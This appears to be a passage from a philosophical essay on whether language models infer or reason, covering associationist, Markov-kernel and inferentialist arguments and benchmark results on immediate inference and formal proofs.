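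Gottlieb and colleagues are more convincing when they suggest that there could be thinkers who make no inferences. When someone jumps from "unscrupulous" to "lawyer", we say that the first word made him think of the second. A mind that only made such associations would still think, though it would not be rational by Stoljar and Zhang's definition, because it would make no correct inferences. So a model might think even if it never makes a correct inference. This doesn't show that models reason, however, since association isn't reasoning.

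### Four ways to change a model

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models have minds, they have minds of this purely associative kind. They use "transition" loosely, for any movement from one thought to another:

1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition, and rational intervention can't, then the transition is probably associative.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's transitions, and rational intervention can't.
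3. So a language model's transitions are probably associative.

Extinction weakens an association by repeatedly presenting one thing without the other. A dog that salivates at a bell will eventually stop if the bell keeps ringing and no food comes. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to something, as when a shock collar teaches a dog not to leave the yard. Reasons have no such effect, so you would still associate bananas with yellow even if you learned that they are really red.

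The argument for the second premise considers four ways of changing a model's behaviour, one of which is to continue its pretraining. A model that had seen only the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always continue "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then trained it on all of Wikipedia, where the two words hardly ever occur together, "peacefully" would gradually replace "furiously". Gottlieb and colleagues classify this as extinction.

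Developers can also fine-tune a model. Suppose it has learned the reply "that's a stupid question" from internet forums. Human raters give the reply low scores, training adjusts the weights to raise the expected score, and the model stops using it. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as counterconditioning, with the low score serving as the shock collar. They don't assume that the model feels anything, because the score only has to discourage the behaviour.

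Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, makes a model that always answered "France" when asked where Paris is start to vary its answer. Gottlieb and colleagues compare this to electrodes that make you think of food whenever you try to solve an equation. The electrodes would disrupt inference and association equally, so you couldn't tell from the disruption which of the two you had been doing.

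That leaves chatting, which they admit is the difficult case. If you tell a model that 1 goes to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 7, and ask about 4, it can answer 9, as if it had worked out that *y* = 2*x* + 1. They grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but they argue that a message can't act as a reason for the model:

- Some reasons only count in favour of something, while others actually move a person. Health is a reason to eat vegetables, even for a man who eats them only to please his parents.
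- "Baltimore is not in Texas" counts against thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas. For it to move the model, the model would have to believe it. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasons are beliefs, propositions or facts, but on every view the person has to believe the relevant proposition.
- A model's beliefs, if it has any, depend entirely on its weights, and chatting leaves the weights frozen.
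- So the message never becomes a belief, and it can't be the model's reason for anything.

A message might also work rationally by redirecting the model's attention. On the philosopher Susanna Siegel's account, we can assess attention as rational or irrational only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, an employer might skim part of a CV because of something he inferred from a prejudice. To apply this account to a language model, we would first have to know whether it infers.

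### A belief held in the context

Frozen weights show at most that a message can't give a model a lasting belief. Gottlieb and colleagues count both standing beliefs and judgments made at a particular moment as thoughts. You believe that whales are mammals even while asleep, but you judge it only when it comes to mind. Suppose a woman can no longer form lasting memories. Someone tells her that all whales are mammals and that all mammals have kidneys, and she concludes that whales have kidneys. She will have forgotten the conversation by tomorrow, but she accepted the premises and drew the conclusion because of them.

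The vectors that a model computes from a message might play the role that judgments play in a person's reasoning. Every later forward pass can use them as long as the message stays in the context. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like state in a model. The state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other such states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model produces. None of these criteria requires the state to be stored in the weights. The first is awkward to apply when a message describes invented animals, because the model can only be faithful to what it has been told, but the other three apply without difficulty.

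Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the message hasn't changed the model's dispositions. If you correct the model about Baltimore and then open a new conversation, it will make the same mistake. But giving people reasons doesn't usually change how they infer either. Someone who learns the truth about bananas gives up a premise but keeps her rules of inference. If a model had its rules in its weights and some of its premises in its context, a message would change its conclusions without changing its weights. We do observe this, but we might observe the same in a purely associative model, since new words in the context would call up new associations.

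So chatting doesn't show that models infer, but frozen weights don't rule it out either. This undermines the second premise, which rules out rational intervention altogether. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that chatting either isn't a rational intervention or can't be recognised as one without presupposing that models infer. If we can't tell whether chatting is a rational intervention, we aren't justified in accepting the premise.

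### What a pupil learns from ticks and crosses

The resemblance of pretraining and fine-tuning to conditioning is weaker support for the argument than it seems, because how someone acquired a way of thinking doesn't settle whether it is associative. Suppose a teacher gives a pupil hundreds of short arguments to complete and marks each answer with a tick or a cross, without explaining why. The pupil guesses at first, but by the end she infers "q" from "If p, then q" and "p", even on subjects that never came up in the exercises. She has learned *modus ponens* through reward and punishment alone.

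Gottlieb and colleagues can accept this example, because their argument requires that *only* conditioning can change the transition. The teacher could also have reasoned with her pupil, perhaps by going through the ways p and q can be true or false. But a user can type the same explanation into a chat window, so the argument again depends on what a message can do.

Developers could also test whether "extinction" is the right word for what training does. Extinction weakens the link between particular things that have stopped occurring together. If developers penalised a model for accepting a certain fallacy about whales, and it then stopped accepting the same fallacy about violins, training would have changed more than a link between two words. Animals also generalise what they learn through conditioning, but mostly to things that resemble the original, and the two arguments resemble each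 other mainly in their form.

### A kernel from contexts to tokens

In a Markov process, what happens next depends only on the present state and not on how the process got there. A language model fits this description if we treat everything in its context as the present state. A Markov kernel is a function that gives, for each state *x*, the probability κ(*y* | *x*) of each possible next item *y*. Højer uses this idea to argue that language models don't reason:

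1. A language model is a Markov kernel from contexts to probabilities for the next token.
2. Training fits these probabilities to the data and doesn't enforce any rule of logic.
3. So when a model's output looks logical, it reflects statistical regularities and not a logical mechanism.
4. To reason is to think in a logical and systematic way.
5. So language models don't reason.

The first premise is true of a model with fixed weights and a limited context. Højer adds that the kernel is implicit, meaning that nobody has written it out as a table. Nobody could, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and contexts of 1,000 tokens, the table would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ rows. The network has to compute each row as needed.

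For this reason the third step doesn't follow. The small program described earlier, which adds B to its list whenever the list contains both A and "If A, then B", is also a Markov kernel. When only one new sentence follows, it gives that sentence a probability of 1. It also has a logical mechanism if anything does. A kernel specifies how probable each output is after each input, so a rule and an enormous table could have the same kernel. Højer asks whether the attention mechanism and the feedforward blocks should change how we think of a model, given that training still only optimises it to predict the next token. They should, because any logical mechanism in the model would be in those components.

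A low loss may require more logical consistency than Højer allows, though he is right that the loss doesn't include a penalty for invalid arguments. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction (2025)* proves that if a suitable test can tell a model's longer outputs from real text, then the model's loss on single tokens can be reduced. Suppose the people who wrote the training text rarely committed some fallacy, and the model commits it often. Counting instances of the fallacy would then distinguish the model's text from theirs, so the model could predict tokens better by avoiding it. This pushes the model to be only as consistent as the training text, which is close to Højer's remark that the only logic enforced is the logic of the data. The theorem also doesn't imply that a real model becomes that consistent, or that it would do so by following a rule.

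Højer proposes two ways to measure how logical a kernel is. The first measures how much the probabilities shift when the context changes in a way that makes no logical difference, such as swapping the two whale premises. The shift is measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If "kidneys" and "lungs" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 before the swap, and 0.8 and 0.2 after it, the distance is 0.1. A perfectly consistent model would score 0. The second measures how closely the kernel follows a rule of inference such as *modus ponens*. Whenever *y* follows from *x* by the rule, κ(*y* | *x*) should be at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that indicates how imperfect the model's "reasoning" is.

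The first measure is useful, but the second wrongly equates what follows from the premises with what a reasoner has to say next. Suppose the context is "If it is raining, the streets are wet. If it is raining, the match is off. It is raining." Two conclusions follow by *modus ponens*, and a model can't give both a probability above one half as the next thing it writes. So δ would be at least 0.5 even for a perfect logician.

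Højer also stresses that nothing guarantees a model's logical consistency. But reasoning can't require such a guarantee, because people reason without one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, from whom Højer takes the idea that irrelevant changes should make no difference, are known for showing how often people's decisions violate it.

### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for a common way of arguing against machine minds, which is to conclude that a system lacks a capacity simply because a less flattering description of its workings is also true. A piano consists of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. In their later survey, they apply the term to the argument that language models can't reason because they only predict tokens. That argument leaves out the later training that optimises models for other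 things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

Systems that all predict tokens can have very different abilities. *Six misconceptions about large language models (2026)* cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genomics databases, which scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes. Models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Token prediction can't explain this difference, because all of the models do it.

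An unflattering description can be part of a good argument only if there is also evidence that a system fitting the description can't have the capacity in question, a condition quoted in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI (2026)*. A mathematical proof that no transformer of a certain size can solve some problem would be such evidence.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments that use a model's training or mechanism to argue against attributing a mind to it. Some of these arguments hold that we don't need to attribute a mind to the model because its training or mechanism already explains its behaviour. According to the paper, such an argument works only if this explanation is better than the mental one and the two really compete, so that we can't accept both.

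Some writers doubt that "it was trained to predict the next token" and "it reasons" are competing explanations of what a language model does. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is both a next-token task and a logical one, and a model might have learned to reason because reasoning helps with such tasks. The next-token explanation is also not obviously better. It is simpler, but it fits whatever a model does and so predicts very little, much as "matter in motion" fits everything people do.

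Højer's argument has trouble with the first test, because a statistical regularity in a model's output doesn't compete with a mechanism that produces it. The test does favour the sceptic in some cases. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on human reports of conscious experience plausibly explains why models produce such reports, and that this competes with the explanation that the models are conscious. The same may be true when a model writes "I can see that this follows", since its training text is full of people saying this.

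According to other arguments, a model's history makes a mental explanation impossible, not just unnecessary. Stoljar and Zhang's argument is one of these if it relies on the fact that models learn from text. Anyone who argues this way has to show both that the capacity requires a certain history and that the model lacks that history. Gottlieb and colleagues rightly deny that they commit the redescription fallacy. They allow that a model may do more than linear algebra, and they propose a test for what kind of thinking it would be doing. Their argument goes wrong in how they apply the test.

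In a related paper, *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask at what level we should describe language models. They point out that few people call these models mere number crunchers, although the models do crunch numbers. We call them token predictors because developers optimised them to predict tokens, but developers then go on to optimise them to answer questions and give advice. The paper likens them to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started refining it for children. WD-40, by contrast, remains a water displacer because its makers never reworked it as a lubricant, although many people use it as one. This argument establishes what a model is for, but not whether the model does it by reasoning. Engineers also optimise search engines to answer questions, and few people would say that a search engine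 reasons.

### "It only transforms representations"

A forward pass consists entirely of transformations of representations. But a process can fit that description whether or not it involves drawing a conclusion, so the description alone can't show that a language model doesn't infer. The argument "it only transforms representations, so it doesn't infer" therefore commits the redescription fallacy unless it includes a further premise. The missing premise is easy to overlook because the word "only" already suggests that no part of the process amounts to drawing a conclusion.

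One premise of the agential argument against reasoning in language models combines two claims. The first is that a model transforms representations by a fixed procedure, and the second is that it performs no mental act of taking its premises to support a conclusion. The engineering facts establish the first claim, but an agential philosopher needs separate support for the second, because inferring it from the first would be a fallacy.

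She could argue that no fixed procedure can amount to such an act, but she would then have to explain how people manage it with brain cells that obey physical laws. She would be safer defending a condition on reasoners by looking at people, and then showing that models fail it. Boghossian's remark that we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning has this form, since it doesn't refer to tokens or matrices. The example of toddlers suggests that responsibility may not be necessary for inference, but the argument does more than redescribe a model's computation.

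She could also use Lerchner's charge, reported in *From Maps to Metabolism (2026)*, that defenders of computational theories commit an "abstraction fallacy" when they treat an abstract computational description as an intrinsic physical process. A researcher who says that a network applies *modus ponens* may be reading a pattern into it, much as the owner of a pocket device reads violins into its sentences. But "applies *modus ponens*" is an abstract description of a brain as well. A critic who uses the charge only against machines has to explain what makes the description more than an abstraction in a person's case. The natural answer is that the person herself draws the conclusion, but it isn't obvious what would count as the self that draws it in a language model.

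## What the reasoner would be

When a woman works out that whales have kidneys, she is clearly the reasoner. With a chatbot, the reasoner could be the network's weights, one run of the network, a whole conversation, the character that speaks in it, or a larger system that adds memory and tools. If inference needs a reasoner, a chatbot can reason only if at least one of these can hold a premise and draw a conclusion from it. We would also expect a reasoner to be able to give up the premise later.

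Suppose a user planning a trip to an island tells a chatbot that she will reach the port on a Sunday. The chatbot writes that the ferry doesn't run on Sundays, so she will have to spend that night at the port. Further down, its itinerary has her on a ferry at four o'clock that day. She points out the conflict, and the chatbot withdraws its statement that the ferry doesn't run on Sundays.

### Weights, runs and conversations

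The weights might hold a premise about the ferry if the training text included its timetable. But they contain nothing about when this user arrives, and they stay frozen while the model is in use, so they can't give up a premise when she objects. The same weights serve many conversations at once. If the chatbot tells another user that the ferry does run on Sundays, the weights would have to accept both claims. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* calls language models "agent smoothies" because training blends tens of millions of documents by people with very different views.

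Both premises are available as vectors in a single forward pass, and attention can combine them. If drawing a conclusion takes only a fraction of a second, it could happen within that pass. But each pass yields only one token, so the chatbot needs about a dozen passes to write that the user will have to spend the night at the port. All of those passes end before she objects, so the chatbot can't respond to her objection by giving up the premise in any of them.

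A conversation, meaning the network together with the text in its context, comes closer to being a reasoner. Premises remain available for as long as they stay in the text, and the network can draw conclusions from them in later passes. A later statement can withdraw a premise, but the original stays in the text, and the withdrawal only makes the network less likely to rely on it.

A conversation is odd because a user can easily undo all this. She can delete her objection and let the chatbot carry on as if she had never made it. She can also copy the conversation and continue both copies, and the chatbot may withdraw one of the two statements in the first copy and the other in the second. It seems best to count the copies as two reasoners with a shared past, since a single reasoner would have come to opposite views about the ferry.

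### The character and its author

The "I" in "I was wrong about the ferry" seems to refer to a helpful assistant with a steady personality. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova discusses Murray Shanahan's suggestion that this assistant is a role the model plays. We can say the character believes or doubts something without attributing those states to the model. Zakharova compares the assistant to a character in a novel who keeps a diary. However detailed the diary is, it doesn't make the character a real thinker, and any thinking behind it was the author's.

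Sherlock Holmes can work out where a stranger has been only because Arthur Conan Doyle connected the clues to the conclusion. The assistant is also a character, so it can't be what does the reasoning. But if it regularly reaches good conclusions about problems that nobody has written about before, some process behind it must be connecting premises to conclusions. That process might belong to the conversation or to a larger system.

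### Whether anything persists

Zakharova's main argument is that language models can't introspect because they lack a persisting subject. Introspection takes time, and it gives you knowledge of *yourself* only if the one who reports a state is the one who has it. She doesn't assume that people have a soul or an inner self. Even Derek Parfit, who denied that they do, thought a person's earlier and later stages must be connected by memories, beliefs and desires, with the right kind of cause. He called this relation R.

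According to Zakharova, nothing in current models amounts to relation R. She draws on Jonathan Birch, who points out that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, and that different data centres may handle different steps. The chat history, which the system adds to each new prompt, connects the steps. She regards this history as an external record and doesn't think a record can make anyone a persisting subject. She allows that models may have rich internal representations, so her argument doesn't depend on calling them mere token predictors.

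Rereading the chat history, though, can put the network back into its earlier states, which rereading a diary doesn't do for a person. If the weights and the earlier text stay the same, the network computes essentially the same vectors for that text as it did before. So if the chatbot's acceptance of the Sunday premise consisted in such vectors, rereading the text brings that acceptance back. Zakharova could say that this is the wrong kind of cause, but Parfit himself thought that any cause would do for what matters in survival. Her stronger argument is that a conversation has few lasting desires or memories to connect its stages.

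Zakharova's conclusion is also about self-knowledge, which inference may not need. Concluding that you'll have to stay at the port takes far less than a lifetime and doesn't require thinking about your own mind. She acknowledges that someone might accept a subject that exists for only one forward pass, and she has a separate argument for that case. If you feel hungry, you can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is you. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification, and she argues that models' reports about themselves lack it.

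Her example is an experiment in which Iulia Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write something and then estimate its own temperature setting. The model could identify a low setting, and a high one when they had it produce more text to examine. Zakharova objects that it could have judged another model's text in the same way. Similarly, a person could use a muddled paragraph to judge whether its writer was anxious, whether or not she wrote it herself.

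If someone had secretly inserted the claim about Sundays into the chatbot's side of the transcript, the chatbot might well have apologised anyway, taking responsibility for a statement it never made. But it could still reason from the statement, just as you can reason from a note in your kitchen without knowing whether you wrote it.

### What keeps a model consistent

Buckner doubts that language models are rational agents because their behaviour changes so easily with the prompt. If you insult a chatbot, it may reply with an angry emoji. If you then delete the insult and replace the emoji with a smiling one, it will carry on as if it had enjoyed a joke. If you keep telling it that it is wrong, it will often switch back and forth between incompatible opinions. Buckner explains that a model can mimic a rational agent's consistency only while something stable in the prompt makes consistent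 behaviour the most likely continuation.

Buckner says this of "pure" models such as GPT-3, trained only to predict text, and allows that it may not apply to later ones. Companies now give chatbots a hidden system prompt that describes how they should behave, and they have lengthened the context window so that more of the conversation can influence each reply. Buckner thinks these changes probably only sidestep the problem, and he seems right, because both work by giving the model more stable text. Training on human ratings, by contrast, can build some steadiness into the weights, so that a chatbot sticks to a well-supported answer even when the user keeps insisting that it is wrong.

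Scratchpads and memory modules go further because the system can write to them itself. Buckner suggests treating the language model as one part of a larger system, where it would do what inner speech does for people. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky observed that children talk themselves through difficult tasks and later do so silently. A child might use a rhyme about rabbit ears to keep track of the steps in tying a shoe. A language model could likewise help modules for memory, perception and planning work together. The reasoner would then be the whole system, just as it is a person who reasons rather than her faculty of language.

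Such a system could look up the ferry timetable, correct its note that there is no Sunday service, cancel the hotel, and use the corrected note in a new conversation a week later. It would have held a premise, drawn a conclusion from it and then given up the premise, all without relying on the user to keep the right text in place. A note that the system checks and corrects functions partly as a belief, unlike an untouched transcript, even if it is still only a record, as Zakharova could object.

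The boundary of this larger system may be hard to draw. If its tools include the ferry company's website, the website might seem to be part of the reasoner. A sensible boundary would include the notes the system can revise when it changes its view, such as its note about Sundays, and exclude the sources it can only consult, such as the company's timetable.

### Commitments and entitlements

Robert Brandom takes the basic unit of language to be a move in the "game of giving and asking for reasons", according to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), and he doesn't look for the reasoner among a system's parts. Anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment, and others can ask what entitles her to it. They keep track of her commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

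A human travel agent who tells a customer that the ferry doesn't run on Sundays is also committed to its not running this Sunday, even if that hasn't occurred to her. If she has read the timetable, she is entitled to her claim. If she then books the customer on a Sunday ferry, her commitments conflict, and she can't remain entitled to both. She has to withdraw one, along with anything that depended on it, and the customer can hold her to the correction.

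Brandom (2025), in *Reasoning and Representing*, starts from Harman's distinction between what implies what and what people do when they infer. His minimal model of a conversation contains assertions, which express acceptance, and denials, which express rejection. An online exposition of his work with Ulf Hlobil, *taking nonlogical concepts seriously*, explains that premises support a conclusion when it would be incoherent to accept them all and reject it. Someone who has asserted the premises and denied the conclusion can restore coherence by withdrawing either an assertion or the denial. Logic doesn't determine which, so she has to choose and answer for her choice.

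A commitment in this sense is a social status, like a debt. You wouldn't expect to find a debt by examining someone's brain, so failing to find a commitment in a network's weights doesn't show that the system has none. That depends on whether the system can take part in the practice.

### Following a rule or fitting a pattern

The paper "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" uses Brandom's account to argue that language models don't understand language. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, reports and extends its argument, which goes roughly as follows:

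1. Sentences have content because people in a community treat one another as committed and entitled to claims.
2. To understand a sentence, you have to follow the norms of this practice, and behaving in a way that fits them isn't enough.
3. Training gives a model statistical patterns of tokens, not a grasp of the norms.
4. So a model doesn't understand what it writes, and it doesn't assert anything.

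The second step rests on a distinction from Wittgenstein. A rule can't consist only of regular behaviour, because then no regular behaviour could be a mistake. It also can't consist only of an instruction you consult, because that would start a regress like Carroll's. Brandom answers that people follow rules by taking part in a practice in which others treat what they do as correct or incorrect.

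The paper supports the third step by comparing a model with a child. When adults correct a child, they treat her as someone who has committed herself to a claim and can put it right. Developers also correct models, but according to the paper, what the models acquire is still statistical. The paper therefore does not count models, as it does young children, as makers of "proto-assertions", which would require partial sensitivity to the norms. It also rejects the idea that a chatbot asserts things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesman does, because usually nobody in particular stands behind the chatbot's words. The paper calls a chatbot's outputs simulations of assertion, even when the chatbot gives reasons and retracts claims "when prompted". Sambrotta proposes the term "degenerate speech acts" for these outputs.

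The weak point is the inference from how a model learns to which rules it can follow, since a pupil could learn *modus ponens* from ticks and crosses alone. Sambrotta (2023) argues in an earlier paper, *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There...*, that following a rule doesn't depend on what is in the mind at all. If so, statistical patterns inside a network can't show that it isn't following a rule. He could answer that the child and the model differ in how others treat them. But that difference depends on us as much as on the model, and we could start to treat models differently.

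Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, draws the opposite conclusion from Brandom. He argues that any system that can play Brandom's game belongs in the space of reasons, and that the complexity of neural networks is no obstacle.

### A theory of meaning that fits

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, find that Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models well. On that theory, a sentence gets its meaning from what follows from it, what supports it and what it rules out, so we don't have to start by showing that an internal state is connected to things in the world. Arai and Tsugawa add that Brandom explains content through language and its norms before he says anything about minds, so they can stay neutral on whether a model has beliefs or intentions.

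Arai and Tsugawa apply Brandom's treatment of inference, substitution and anaphora. Substitution tests what an expression contributes by replacing it with another and seeing which inferences remain good. Anaphora is the link by which "it" in "The ferry is late, but it will come" gets its meaning from "the ferry". Transformers are good at keeping track of such links. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge a tension between Brandom's philosophy and the way networks process language below the level of whole symbols.

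They look for the missing norms partly in training on human preferences. In the method they describe, a reward model gives a score *r*₁ to the answer that people preferred and *r*₂ to the other. Its loss is −ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ). If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 1.31. Training reduces this loss, which pushes the reward model towards people's judgments.

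This brings human standards into training, but the formula records only which answer people preferred. The loss is the same whether a rater marked an answer down for contradicting itself or for being rude. The raters, not the model, also keep score. So Arai and Tsugawa may well be right that a model's sentences have meaning, while Sambrotta may be right that the model isn't a player. A printed timetable, for example, has meaningful sentences but doesn't undertake commitments.

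### The withdrawn statement

Sambrotta considers the chatbot's withdrawal of its claim about Sundays part of the simulation. The user noticed the conflict and demanded a correction, and the chatbot produced the kind of text that usually follows such a demand. *Asymmetric Communication* likewise holds that models' outputs enter into people's assessments but the models don't keep score themselves. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to argue that chatbots adapt to what users write without reflecting on the norms that guide them.

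Marchettoni's criterion allows a more favourable view, because the chatbot recognised an incompatibility and repaired it, which is a move in the game. Arai and Tsugawa can explain why it was the right kind of move without attributing a belief to the chatbot, because "The ferry doesn't run on Sundays" rules out a ferry at four o'clock on Sunday. The critics' point that the chatbot did this only "when prompted" is not a strong objection here, since people also tend to retract things only after someone complains.

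The chatbot's next actions are better evidence than its apology. If it has given up the premise, it should also remove the night at the port from the itinerary, unless the user has another reason to stay. It should reject a bad objection, such as a claim that four o'clock on Sunday falls on Monday. If it accepts that objection just as readily, it is responding to the user's displeasure rather than to the conflict.

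In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet, which had given a short answer on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad pushed the discussion towards morally loaded words, then stipulated a research finding that conflicted with one of the answer's premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it did "not cleanly own withdrawals". Muhammad concludes that the model's explanations are tools in our space of reasons and that the model isn't yet clearly a participant. One answer from one model is thin evidence about language models in general, but how a model responds when its premises are challenged is the right thing to test.

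### Answering for a conclusion

Being ready to revise a conclusion is different from owing others an explanation of it. If the user still believed she had to stay at the port after learning about the Sunday ferry, and had no other reason to believe it, we would doubt that she had ever based this belief on the timetable. So some readiness to revise seems to be part of inference, though people can be stubborn about conclusions they did infer.

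Reasoning doesn't seem to require being answerable to others for it. A spy who works out from a ferry timetable where a courier will be has made an inference, even if she never tells anyone and nobody could ask her about it. Brandom could reply that she can reason in private only because she learned from other people what follows from what. He may be right about where her concepts come from, but that makes answerability part of how she became a reasoner, not part of each inference. Requiring answerability would also mean that toddlers and apes make no inferences until they can take part in giving and asking for reasons.

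Sambrotta grants in his 2023 paper that computers can draw conclusions from premises. He denies that this makes them users of language, because language users have to take responsibility for what they say. He thinks we can't hold today's machines responsible because they can't appreciate punishment or reward as such. That may be a good reason not to blame a chatbot for a missed ferry, but it doesn't show that the chatbot failed to draw a conclusion, since a person indifferent to praise and blame could still read a timetable and work out when to leave.

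Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also focuses on responsibility. He argues that a responsible agent must be able to regard its actions as its own, and that picking tokens at random from a distribution isn't choosing. He further denies that models deliberate, because they select among alternatives by likelihood or consistency without recognising reasons *as* reasons. This last claim is close to Boghossian's taking condition and needs its own defence, because it doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can hold the model to account.

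Being answerable to others is therefore better understood as a condition for being held responsible than as part of inferring. A reasoner need only last long enough to bring its premises together and draw the conclusion, and losing a premise must affect what it concludes. A conversation could meet both conditions even if it ended a minute later and no one could ever ask it to explain its conclusion.

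## Tests of what models conclude

The inferences Kant called immediate need only one premise, so a model that couldn't draw them reliably would be unlikely to manage any harder kind of reasoning.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Inference*, wrote a benchmark of 5,284 problems to test such inferences. They took pairs of terms such as "mammal" and "animal" from sources such as the online database Wikidata, and gave eight models from 2024 and 2025 three traditional operations to carry out:

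- **Conversion** swaps the two terms. "No whale is a fish" becomes "No fish is a whale", but "All whales are mammals" gives only "Some mammals are whales".
- **Obversion** switches between affirming and denying, and negates the second term. "All whales are mammals" becomes "No whales are non-mammals".
- **Contraposition** swaps the terms and negates both. "All whales are mammals" becomes "All non-mammals are non-whales".

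Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.4 percent and OpenAI's o3 scored 97.9 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 60.6 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 57.4 percent, and four open models between 16 and 44 percent. When converting sentences of the form "All S are P", GPT-4.1 was right 2 percent of the time and the open models were never right.

These low scores partly measure knowledge of vocabulary. Refusals and badly formatted answers made up almost all of GPT-4.1's errors on conversion. Adding definitions and worked examples to the prompt raised the mid-sized models' accuracy on contraposition by 74 percentage points. Someone who has never heard the word "contraposition" would also do badly at first, even if she knows that whatever isn't a mammal isn't a whale.

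In a second task, the researchers told the models that one sentence was true and asked whether another with the same terms was true, false or undetermined. o3 scored only 77.1 percent. It was almost perfect on eight of the twelve relations but got no more than 38 percent on each of the other four, such as the step from "All S are P" to "Some S are P". These four hold only if at least one S exists. Modern logic doesn't share traditional logic's assumption that one does, so if o3 answered "undetermined", it was correct by modern standards.

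Jiang and colleagues see such results as a sign that models sometimes reason from structure and sometimes match surface patterns. Even o3's results give some support to this view. Converting "All S are P" into "Some P are S" also assumes that there are S's, and o3 got 96.8 percent of these conversions right. It seems to have followed traditional logic in this task and modern logic in the other, perhaps because the word "conversion" prompted it to apply the textbook rule.

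Jiang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on immediate inferences alone. Its accuracy on them rose from 39 to 91 percent, but its accuracy on syllogisms fell from 35 to 32 percent. Training it on syllogisms alone instead raised its accuracy on syllogisms to 77 percent but lowered its accuracy on immediate inferences to 34 percent. The researchers call immediate inference the foundation of other logical reasoning, and they found gains, mostly small, on seven other benchmarks. But if the model had learned what "all" and "no" contribute to any argument, it should have improved at syllogisms too, so it seems more likely that it learned one kind of exercise. The researchers trained only two models, both small, and larger ones may generalise better.

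### Proofs in meaningless letters

A correct answer can come from a bad argument, so some researchers ask for the whole argument. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) gave models 300 conclusions to prove from premises made of meaningless symbols, such as "If A2, then A3", so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Each step of a proof gives a new statement and cites up to five earlier ones that it follows from. A program accepts the step only if the earlier statements guarantee the new one.

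Gemini 3.1 proved 72 percent of the conclusions, GPT-5.2 proved 53 percent and the older GPT-4o proved 1 percent. Seventy of the problems were disguised puzzles about colouring a network of points with three colours so that no two linked points match. In more than a dozen of them, Gemini 3.1 identified the puzzle behind the letters. In one, it found four points that were all linked to one another, so three colours weren't enough. The models did worst on problems where finding the contradiction requires counting across all the premises, and no model solved as many as 40 percent of those.

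Many proofs failed at very simple steps. GPT-5.2 at one point derived A15 from "A16 or A15", which is like concluding that it is Tuesday because it is Monday or Tuesday. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested whether nine leading models could recognize such errors. They took one faulty step from every proof that contained a logical error and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps and gave correct counterexamples.

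To measure this, Arkoudas and Batzoglou define when one answer binds another. Someone who says that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that Paris is in France. In the same way, a model that writes a proof is bound to accept each of its steps. This is close to Brandom's idea that an assertion commits the speaker to what follows from it. If *r* is the share of a model's proofs that conflict with its own separate judgments, their "epistemic stability index" is

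1 − log(1 + 5*r*) / log 6.

The index is 1 if no proof conflicts with those judgments and 0 if every proof does. The logarithm makes the first few conflicts lower the index most.

| Model | Conclusions proved | Proofs with a step the model later rejected | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 58 of 300 (19%) | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 72% | 61 of 300 (20%) | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 91 of 300 (30%) | 0.48 |
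| GPT-5 | 37% | 160 of 300 (53%) | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 161 of 300 (54%) | 0.27 |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou read the index as a probability and say that a proof by GPT-5.2 has a nearly 40 percent chance of conflicting with the model's other judgments. The logarithm in the index makes this about twice the real figure of 19 percent. Only two of the nine models contradicted themselves in more than half of their proofs.

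The faulty steps were also rare compared with the sound ones. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.2 made about nine logical errors per thousand lines of proof, and GPT-5 about forty. If errors are independent, a 50-line proof has a 63 percent chance of containing none at GPT-5.2's rate and a 13 percent chance at GPT-5's. A modest difference in reliability per step can therefore greatly change how many proofs succeed.

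Defenders of the computational view need a way to distinguish a model that lacks a rule from one that has the rule but sometimes fails to apply it. These results help somewhat, since GPT-5.2 can tell that "A15" doesn't follow from "A16 or A15", so its mistake looks like a failure to apply a rule it has. But judging a step and taking one may depend on different processes, so a model could judge steps well without having any rule that governs the steps it takes.

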